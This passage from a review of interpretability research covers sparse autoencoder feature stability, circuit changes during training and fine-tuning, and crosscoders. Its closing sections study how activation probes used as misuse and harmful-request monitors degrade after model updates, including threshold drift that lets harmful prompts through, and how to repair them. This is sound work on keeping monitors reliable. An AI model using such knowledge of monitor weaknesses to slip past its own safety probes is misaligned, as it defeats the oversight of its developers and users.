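ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E and the constants b turn the activation h into z, which has one number for each latent. The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix D is one latent's decoder vector. The SAE multiplies each active latent's decoder vector by the latent's value in z, then adds the results and the constants c to get ĥ, its reconstruction of h. If only latents 5 and 90 are active, with values of 3 and 1, the reconstruction is 3d₅ + d₉₀ + c.

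An SAE's dictionary usually has far more latents than the activation has dimensions. For example, GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and an SAE for it might have 16,384 latents. Researchers use such large dictionaries because they suspect that models store more features than their activations have dimensions, an idea known as superposition.

In the original design, σ is ReLU and training minimises

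‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣzᵢ

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises latents for being active. A TopK SAE drops the second term and keeps only the k largest latents for each token. Under either design, training starts from random weights and can produce many different dictionaries, because many of them have a slightly lower loss than any similar dictionary.

An SAE's features can therefore differ because researchers trained either the SAE or the model itself from another seed. Changing only the SAE's seed tests whether SAE training produces consistent features for the same model. Comparing two models that each have their own SAE mixes both sources of variation.

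### Two autoencoders on one model

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP block of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents under the strict rule described earlier, which compares both encoder and decoder vectors. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

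Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched latents only slowly. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight, so the nine together contained roughly 100,000 latents that appeared only once. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero.

Some of these orphan latents are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then measured how well the description predicted which texts would activate it. Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but many orphans also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher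 who trained only that other SAE could have missed the legal feature.

### Stable and unstable features

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues estimated how likely each feature is to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 small, took one SAE as the reference and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature's reappearance probability is

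p = (number of other SAEs with a matching feature) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few features were close to it. About half of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 8 to 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable features had a much larger effect than switching off unstable ones, both on the quality of the autoencoder's reconstruction and on how well GPT-2 predicted text when it had to use that reconstruction. This was true even though the team switched off four unstable features for every stable one, to compensate for unstable features being active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones).

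Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Descriptions of unstable features often concern spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while descriptions of stable features more often concern phrases or grammar, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable.

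Features that activate more often also tend to be more consistent. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched latents between SAEs trained on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. But Paulo and Belrose found many orphans that were active more often than latents shared by all nine of their SAEs.

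### Why the percentages differ so much

The average reappearance probability is also the average share of features that match between two SAEs, so it measures the same kind of quantity as the percentages from Paulo and Belrose. But the two teams measured it under different conditions:

| Source | Model and location | Latents | What must match | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP block | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
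| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, MLP block | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 small, residual stream | 16,384 | Decoder only | 75% |

The matching rule alone can greatly change how many features count as the same. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook applied both rules to the same SAEs, which they had trained on images of handwritten digits. With one common training recipe, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict test.

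The choice of model probably explains less of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, and 53 to 57% of the features, depending on the layer, reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. This standard is harder to meet than matching one other SAE, yet a larger share of features met it than the 42% that passed the strict rule. The remaining differences include the matching rule and the use of the residual stream instead of an MLP block.

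Small dictionaries tend to be more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* reports that an average of 93.3% of latents matched between seeds for an SAE with just 15 latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the proportion fell from 91.8% with 512 latents to 54.5% with 32,768, though the larger SAE also had twice as many active latents per token. Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite in an early layer of GPT-2 small, where the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents.

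The number of active latents per token also affects feature stability. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70m at each of three settings. With 64 active latents per token, 64% of latents had a decoder match in both other SAEs, compared with 56% at 128 and 3% at 256. Most latents at the 256 setting were never active, but even among those that were, only about 16% were stable.

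Jedryszek and Crook used the same layer of the same model as Lim and colleagues, but fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match without any special treatment. Their SAEs had twice as many latents, and the training settings also differed. The match rate from one training recipe is therefore a poor guide to the rate from another, even for the same model.

Most of these figures probably overstate how well fully independent SAEs would agree, because Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this makes the SAEs easier to match, and that the stable features might not survive a different order.

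### Convenient descriptions or real structure

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that its latents are not a complete list of the features the model uses. Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable features still reflect real structure, which each SAE describes with a different set of directions.

Two SAEs could find the same structure in a model but divide it into different latents. Suppose a model represents some property as a point in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either SAE can produce any point in the plane by adding positive amounts of at most two of its directions. But the closest directions from the two SAEs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of the latents would count as a match. The choice between the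 two sets of directions is arbitrary, since both cover the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. In GPT-2, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones. The main directions occupied by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features in other SAEs.

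The result for GPT-2 is weaker evidence than the artificial example because the unstable features effectively spanned about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, and even two random subspaces of that size would overlap a great deal. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which is better evidence of shared structure. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove every unstable feature arises this way.

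Song and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that SAEs can find a consistent set of features. They rely on a theorem about activations that are exact sums of k directions from a dictionary. If no two such sums are the same, enough data will determine the dictionary completely, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The version they use guarantees this for a particular set of

k × C(n, k)²

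examples, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. With 16,384 latents and k = 64, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. The theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, which real SAEs don't achieve. It shows that a unique answer can exist, but gives little assurance that training will find it.

Disagreement between SAEs doesn't prove that the features are unreal, either. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments, the data contained 80 known features and each SAE had 160 latents. The known features had an average cosine of 0.95 with their matched latents, but latents from two SAEs matched at only 0.77. Because each SAE had more latents than there were features, it could represent the same features in several ways.

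Real models may have many more features than an SAE can capture. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, a few common and most rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four still explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, mostly by finding the common features.

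Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Google's Gemma-2-2B while forcing every decoder direction to stay close to its random starting value. On a test of how well descriptions predict a latent's activity, these SAEs scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. They observed that the decoder directions of ordinary SAEs stay near their starting values too, which would make the features depend directly on the seed. But that can't explain the stable features in GPT-2, because random directions in 768 dimensions almost never have a cosine similarity as high as 0.7. Those features must have moved far from their starting values to match in nearly every run.

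The evidence therefore supports different interpretations for different latents. Common features that recur in almost every SAE are probably more than a convenient description. Some unstable latents may be arbitrary directions within a real region, and others may be mostly a product of the random initialization.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any features an SAE finds in it must come from the text or the network's design. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, some with trained weights and some with random ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). In the larger models, descriptions of the SAE latents were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

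Latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while latents in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract features. A random network still turns each token into a consistent activation, so an SAE can find single-word latents that are easy to describe.

Consistency distinguishes a trained model from a random one much better than feature descriptions do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2, the share of stable features was far lower than in the real GPT-2 across a wide range of cut-offs, although many descriptions still scored well. The stable features in the real GPT-2 therefore can't come from the text alone. This is good evidence that they reflect something the model learned, though it doesn't establish that the model uses them.

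### Making features more consistent

Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, this increased the strictly shared proportion of live latents (those that survived training) from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also eliminated about 90% of the latents. At one setting, it left 1,699 out of 16,384, so the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would do much the same, but they didn't test one.

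They also used the latents to steer the model's output, succeeding 13.0% of the time with the penalty and 6.3% without it. However, 115 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had no valid description, and the researchers left them out. Counting all of those as failures would lower the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%.

Changing the SAE's design can also improve consistency, usually with a trade-off. In the GPT-2 experiments, 81% of the features in a ReLU SAE were stable, compared with 52% in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents, but the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variation in the activations and the TopK SAE 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more consistent, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Song and colleagues chose the most consistent settings for each design and averaged the similarity of all matched latents, and their ReLU SAE had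 many rarely active latents that lowered its average. Which design is more consistent may therefore depend on the settings and the measure.

Longer training makes SAE features more stable, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of data instead of the seed and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma-2-2B, the strictly shared proportion rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the fully trained SAE, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an SAE's features have stabilized.

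Pooling several SAEs avoids most of these drawbacks but still requires extra training. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two standard tests and slightly worse on two others. An SAE built from the features that reappeared least often did worse than one given the same brief training from random weights.

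Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely. They propose the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one matching between two SAEs:

(1/n) max Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are matched decoder directions, and the maximum is over all possible matchings. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, which is an average cosine, not the share of latents that matched. With a cut-off of 0.7, all pairs would pass if each had a cosine of 0.8, but only half would pass if half had a cosine of 1 and the rest 0.6. Both cases give a score of 0.80, and reporting the distribution of similarities as well would distinguish them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, also recommends reporting consistency alongside reconstruction error.

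Some object that a single SAE is good enough for exploration and that a focus on consistency could discourage it. Song and colleagues accept that such exploration is valuable but want evidence of consistency for stronger claims, such as those about safety.

Researchers may not always need several SAEs to tell which latents are stable. Lim and colleagues predicted stability from six measurements of a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable latent, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to those of its nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents with closer neighbours were more likely to recur, although the team had expected the opposite.

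Crowded regions might offer more chances for a false match, so Lim and colleagues checked whether matched latents were active on the same tokens. The typical correlation was 0.90 for matched latents and at most 0.03 for the next-best candidates, so the matches were genuine, at least in what the latents respond to. A predictor trained on Pythia-70m also worked on Pythia-410m and, after some rescaling, on GPT-2 small, though less well.

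### Features in separately trained models

Retraining the model as well as the SAE makes the comparison harder. Even after McCann rotated the Pythia models' activations, the average correlation between a latent's activity in two models was at most 0.44. Lim and colleagues found a much higher correlation of 0.90 within one model, but they counted only stable latents, while McCann averaged over all latents. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the difference comes from retraining the model.

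Whole sets of features may be more alike than individual latents. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the spaces that SAE features form in different language models. According to Lim and colleagues, it found that similar spaces appear across models, especially in the middle layers. In a control, SAEs trained on a model with random weights had little similarity to those trained on the real model, so the text alone can't explain the similarity. But two spaces can be similar overall even if few of their latents match.

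The best way to separate variation between SAE training runs from variation between models is to train several SAEs on each of several models. Patil, R A and Honnavar (2026) did this in *PHYSSAE* for small networks that solve physics equations. They trained networks with three different seeds for each of six equations, and three SAEs on each network. Even on the same network, only 1 to 2% of latents matched with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.33 to 0.37, not far above the roughly 0.27 expected for the best match among 512 random directions in a space of that size.

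Physical properties were easier to find again than particular latents. For one equation describing a fast-moving wave, every network had a latent that closely tracked position relative to the wave. The correlation averaged 0.94 and varied by less than 0.01 between network seeds. Patil and colleagues also report that how widely a latent's effects spread was stable across network seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations. But their main results table lists variation of 0.11 to 0.33, which appears to combine differences between seeds with differences between physical properties, so the table doesn't clearly support that claim.

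## Does a finding survive further training and fine-tuning?

During pretraining, one attention head can lose its role and another can take it over while the model still solves the task in the same steps. Fine-tuning starts from a network that already has its heads, neurons and directions, so a fine-tuned model should resemble its parent more than it resembles a model trained from another seed. Researchers can often reuse the parent's autoencoder or probe on the fine-tuned model. But a detector with a fixed cut-off can fail after an update even if the model still represents what the detector was built to detect.

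### Heads that change roles during pretraining

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 checkpoints, the last after 300 billion tokens. The team studied four tasks, including IOI and choosing a pronoun that fits a name. For each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

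Name mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens at every model size that learned IOI, about when the models became able to do the task. Individual heads did not always keep the role. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Near the end of training, the same model's main successor head, which raises the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that behaviour, and a head six layers later began doing this at the same time. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly constant throughout.

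To see whether the method changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out the IOI circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps: detecting the repeated name, passing this information on and producing the answer. They then scored each step at earlier checkpoints:

score = effect of ablating the heads for this step / effect of ablating all heads that could have the same influence

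The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. They did not change abruptly when heads swapped roles. This is good evidence that the method stayed broadly the same, because the team identified the heads again at each checkpoint by testing what they did. But a score of 50% leaves half the effect unexplained, and that half could have changed. Tigges and colleagues tested only IOI, and they warn that harder tasks, which allow more possible methods, might behave differently.

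The lists of components in the circuits were more stable in larger models, but the pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training. Some of that change may be noise from the circuit search. Noise is less likely to explain the heads that changed roles, because separate tests of their behaviour showed the change.

The same type of attention head can also have opposite effects in different models. Copy suppression heads lower the probability of a repeated word that the model already expects. When the task is to predict a name, they lower the probability of the right name in GPT-2 small, but in the Pythia models they help by lowering the probability of the wrong one.

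### Neurons and overall layout

The few neurons with close counterparts in other seeds are fairly stable over training. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* tracked them in five GPT-2 small models, using Gurnee and colleagues' cut-off of 0.5. The share of neurons that met it was 4.74% a quarter of the way through training, 5.56% halfway through and 5.71% at three quarters. The share also rose under stricter and looser cut-offs, though the percentages differed.

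More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and more than 90% in the last two layers. By chance, fewer than 6% would have been. Neurons about a third of the way through the network stopped being universal more often. They may not have changed much, because a small drop in correlation or a change in a neuron's counterpart can move the neuron below the cut-off.

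*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* reports that ablating the universal neurons in the first layer disturbed the models' predictions far more than ablating those in any deeper layer. It also states that ablating all the other neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean the models hardly need about 94% of their neurons, so the comparison may have used a smaller control group.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared the development of four seeds of a tiny transformer with two layers and 16 attention heads. They measured how each head affects each token by making many small random changes to the head's weights. The result is the head's susceptibility to that token:

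χ = −Cov(change in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. If the changes that harm the model overall harm this token's prediction even more, χ is negative and the head probably helps predict the token. A positive χ means the head probably makes that prediction worse. Each token in its context gets 16 χ values, one per head. The team mapped the tokens, placing those with similar values close together.

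The four seeds used different heads for tasks such as induction, but their maps looked similar. Word endings, numbers and repeated sequences each had their own area, and these areas formed in a similar way during training. In the seed the team examined most closely, repeated sequences separated from the other tokens between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit formed. The maps also showed a cluster of spaces arranged by how many spaces came before them, which suggests the model counts spaces.

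Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that which head does what can differ between seeds, but the overall organisation is to some degree universal. Their evidence is mostly visual, and the mapping method can distort distances. In the main seed, a single direction also accounted for about 95% of the variation between tokens, so the maps could look similar overall even if many details differed.

### Why a fine-tune should resemble its parent

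Researchers have to align two models trained from different seeds before comparing them, but they can skip this step when comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent, because the fine-tuned model starts with all of the parent's weights. Head 9 in layer 9 starts as the same head, and a direction in the residual stream starts with the same meaning. Further training is unlikely to rearrange them, because swapping two heads or rotating the whole stream leaves the output unchanged and so doesn't reduce the loss.

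Fine-tuning is also usually brief. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that it takes far less computation than pretraining, and they expect its effects to be limited in scope for that reason. Some methods restrict the changes further. The most common, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), keeps each original table of weights W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

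W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 16,000 numbers.

Even so, a circuit may not survive further training. A small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, and a model that learns a new skill has to compute something it didn't compute before.

### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

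Early studies found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens mechanisms a model already has. Chhabra and colleagues found this for IOI, and Prakash and colleagues (2024) found it for entity tracking in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that such studies chose tasks the models could already do, or fine-tuned on general data. They instead used five kinds of math problem that the models initially did badly on. In one experiment, LoRA raised accuracy on adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 from 18.3% to 78.3%.

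At each checkpoint of the fine-tuning, they kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit and counted what had changed since the previous one:

change rate = average number of changes between checkpoints / number in the initial circuit

Wang, Hu and colleagues computed this rate separately for nodes (heads and MLP blocks) and edges. In three tasks, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, while the early layers changed very little. They conclude that fine-tuning on a new skill mainly changes the connections between existing components.

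Part of this gap arises because a node leaves a circuit only when it loses all its edges. Suppose a circuit connects four heads by the edges A→B, B→C and C→D, and fine-tuning replaces these with A→C, B→D and A→D. Every edge has changed, but all four heads are still in the circuit. Edges close to the 5% cut-off can also enter or leave the circuit by chance, and the change rate isn't adjusted for this. However, the number of changes fell as fine-tuning continued, which chance alone would not explain.

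A second experiment gives better evidence that the changed edges matter. The team found the five layers with the most edge changes and gave them larger LoRA updates than the rest. On the same arithmetic task, the model reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they picked the five layers at random. One practical drawback is that finding the layers requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that circuits move even when a model has already mastered the task. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B and measured how far a circuit had moved:

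distance = Σ |I_before − I_after|

Here I is an edge's effect on the output, and the sum runs over all edges. They report that fine-tuning replaced many of the critical components for a gender task that the model already got right more than 85% of the time. Attention components changed much more than MLP components.

The distance doesn't distinguish replacement from strengthening. If two edges have effects of 1 and 2 and both double, the distance is 3, although the circuit is the same. If the two edges swap effects, the distance is only 2. The finding that critical components changed is therefore more informative than the distance itself.

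The difference between attention and MLP components may also be partly noise. Chen, Chen and colleagues compared circuits found on different random fifths of the data. Even within one checkpoint, attention components agreed less than MLP components, so they would also appear to change more between checkpoints.

The disagreement with the earlier studies is smaller than it first appears, because Chen, Chen and colleagues also found that circuits change less for tasks the model has mastered than for tasks it still has to learn. So a circuit map of the parent model is probably a reasonable first guess at the fine-tuned model's circuit for a skill the parent already had, but a poor one for a skill it lacked.

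### Predicting a circuit before fine-tuning

Some engineers find the circuit for a task, freeze everything else and fine-tune only that circuit. If the circuit moves during training, they will have frozen parts the model needs. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) try to avoid this by predicting which parts will matter after fine-tuning.

They first fine-tune the model very lightly, on 1% of the data and with 1% of the usual learning rate. The small change in the weights, Δθ, gives the direction of training. They then estimate how important each part would become if the weights moved K times as far:

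E(after) ≈ E(before) + ½[S(before) + S(before + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

E is the importance of a part, and S is how quickly E changes with the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and E = w², so S = 2w. If w starts at 1, the light fine-tuning raises it by 0.1, and K is 10, then w should end at 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. S rises from 2 to 4 along the way, averaging 3. Multiplying that average by the distance w moves, which is 1, and adding the starting value of E, also 1, gives an estimate of 4, exactly the true value of E at w = 2. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow a straight line and nobody knows its length in advance, so the team averaged the estimate over ten values of K.

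They tested the predictions on Mistral-7B by fine-tuning only the top 20% of weights under different rankings. The results for arithmetic were:

| Which weights they trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predicted to matter after fine-tuning | 98.8% |
| Important in the lightly tuned model | 87.2% |
| Important in the original model | 55.8% |
| Random choice | 43.8% |
| All weights | 15.7% |

The original model's map was only somewhat better than a random choice, as expected if the circuit moves. But training all the weights did worse than training a random fifth of them, which should not normally happen. The training settings evidently suited partial training, so it is hard to know how large the gaps would be under better settings. When the team ranked whole weight matrices instead of single weights, the lightly tuned model did almost as well as the prediction, at 99.6% against 100%.

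Higher accuracy is also only indirect evidence that a predicted circuit matches the one that forms. Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the two circuits and report that the predicted circuit was closer to the fully fine-tuned model's circuit than the circuits of the original and lightly tuned models were.

### Autoencoders from the base model

A chat model is a fine-tune of a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Training a new SAE for every chat model takes a lot of compute, so researchers would like to reuse one from the base model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested whether this works on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked words. It compared two SAEs with identical settings, one trained on the base model and one on the version tuned to follow instructions. The researchers inserted each SAE into the tuned model and measured how much worse the model's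 predictions became.

The two SAEs did about equally well at five layers from layer 1 to layer 23. The base model's SAE failed to transfer only at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. McCann's SAE often failed to transfer between models trained from different seeds unless McCann first aligned the models' activations. The two studies used different models and measures, but we would expect this contrast if a fine-tuned model keeps its base model's coordinates.

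Good predictions don't prove that each latent kept its meaning, though researchers sometimes assume that it did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, took an SAE with about 2.1 million latents, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, and applied it to conversations with post-trained versions of the model. An SAE trained on the base model also can't have learned a feature that first appears during fine-tuning.

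### Crosscoders and features that only look new

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which makes it better suited to finding what fine-tuning added. It takes the activations of the base and chat models on the same text and describes both with one set of latents. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model:

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ d_base,ⱼ + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ d_chat,ⱼ + b_chat

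Here fⱼ is the activity of latent j, which is the same in both lines, and the two b terms are constants. If a latent is useful only for the chat model, its base vector should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A latent whose base and chat vectors are equally long scores 0.5, and one with no base vector scores 1. Minder and colleagues call latents that score above 0.9 "chat-only". Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced crosscoders in 2024, had already found such latents. The natural explanation was that fine-tuning had created new concepts.

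Minder and colleagues show that the training procedure can produce such latents even when the base model has the concept too. The original crosscoder keeps its latents sparse by penalising

Σ fⱼ (‖d_base,ⱼ‖ + ‖d_chat,ⱼ‖)

This penalty can shrink a weak base vector to zero. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1, and its true strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If training minimises the squared error plus 0.8 times the length of each vector, the best lengths are 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The score then rises from 0.85 to 1, so a concept that the base model represents weakly looks entirely new in the chat model.

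The penalty also allows a crosscoder to split one shared concept into two latents, one with only a chat vector and the other with only a base vector, both active on the same text. The total length of the vectors is the same as for a single shared latent, so the penalty is the same. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To check a suspicious latent, they find the multiple of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They also run the test separately on the part of the base activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, to tell which of the two problems has occurred.

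In Gemma 2 2B, the original type of crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents as chat-only, but many of them overlapped with ordinary shared latents on this test. The team then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising the length of their vectors. This discourages splitting a concept across two latents, because each one takes up a place. The new crosscoder initially labelled fewer latents as chat-only, but far more of them passed the test. Some responded to false information or to personal questions, and several were related to different reasons for refusing a request.

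The comparison covers one pair of models at one layer. Crosscoders may also share the instability of other sparse autoencoders, so a second crosscoder could divide the same changes into different latents.

### Probes that read a changed model

A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum of a model's activations, that takes little compute to run. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that research on probes has informed misuse detection in public versions of Gemini. A company that updates its model may leave an old probe in place, so it needs to know whether the probe still works.

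Some probes keep working through much of pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict how well a model will do on a task. It measured them by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). One type of probe, trained after 200,000 steps, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. A type based on LoRA fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints, so how well a probe lasts depends on its type as well as on the model.

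Probes can also transfer well from a base model to its post-trained version. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes that detect a text's authorship from activations at the words of the text. Moving the probes between versions lowered d′, the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, by at most 0.15 at any depth on average across models. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, authorship became harder to decode after post-training. Even probes trained on the post-trained version did less well there in four of the six model families, on at least one set of texts.

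In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found much larger losses after fine-tuning. Duan trained probes for four purposes, such as detecting harmful requests or private information, on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes read the last token of the prompt, which may be one reason they transferred less well. Duan then updated the models in several ways and tested the unchanged probes on them.

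Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, reduced the probes' AUROC by more than 0.05 in only 1 to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54%. Across all updates, AUROC fell by this much in 57% of cases for privacy probes but only 8% for probes that detect requests the model should refuse. The 2,520 cases are not independent, since many involve the same update at different layers or probes trained on overlapping data.

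The information had mostly survived. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A repair that needed no labels also worked. Duan ran the old and new models on the same prompts and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe would work on them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, though a repair only had to recover half the loss or bring AUROC above 0.70. Using a random rotation instead, or fitting the map on mismatched prompts, made the probes worse.

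Describing activations by their similarity to a set of reference examples can also make a probe more durable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that one version of this approach held up better than standard probes when Qwen models were fine-tuned on refusals.

### Thresholds that no longer fit

AUROC can miss a failure that matters in practice. It depends only on the order of the scores, but a working detector also needs a threshold above which it flags a prompt. Shire and Kim set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the threshold or the probe. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons, and by the criteria Duan used, none of the probes had gone stale.

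An update can raise the false positive rate without changing AUROC. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags about 15% of them. The scores of harmful prompts also rise by 1.3, so the order of the scores and the AUROC stay the same.

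The damage varied between updates. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by half or more in one, which would also let more harmful prompts through. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. Shire and Kim describe another 2026 study, which found that thresholds drift less when developers update a model that is already post-trained than when they update a base model.

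The map that Duan recommends does not reliably solve this problem. In the first nine comparisons by Shire and Kim, one version of it preserved AUROC but left the false-alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 every time. Shire and Kim corrected the rate more simply by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. This repair required no new labels and brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. According to the other study they describe, it works only if the stored prompts come from the same population as those used to validate the original threshold.

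## Do whole representations converge even where their parts differ?

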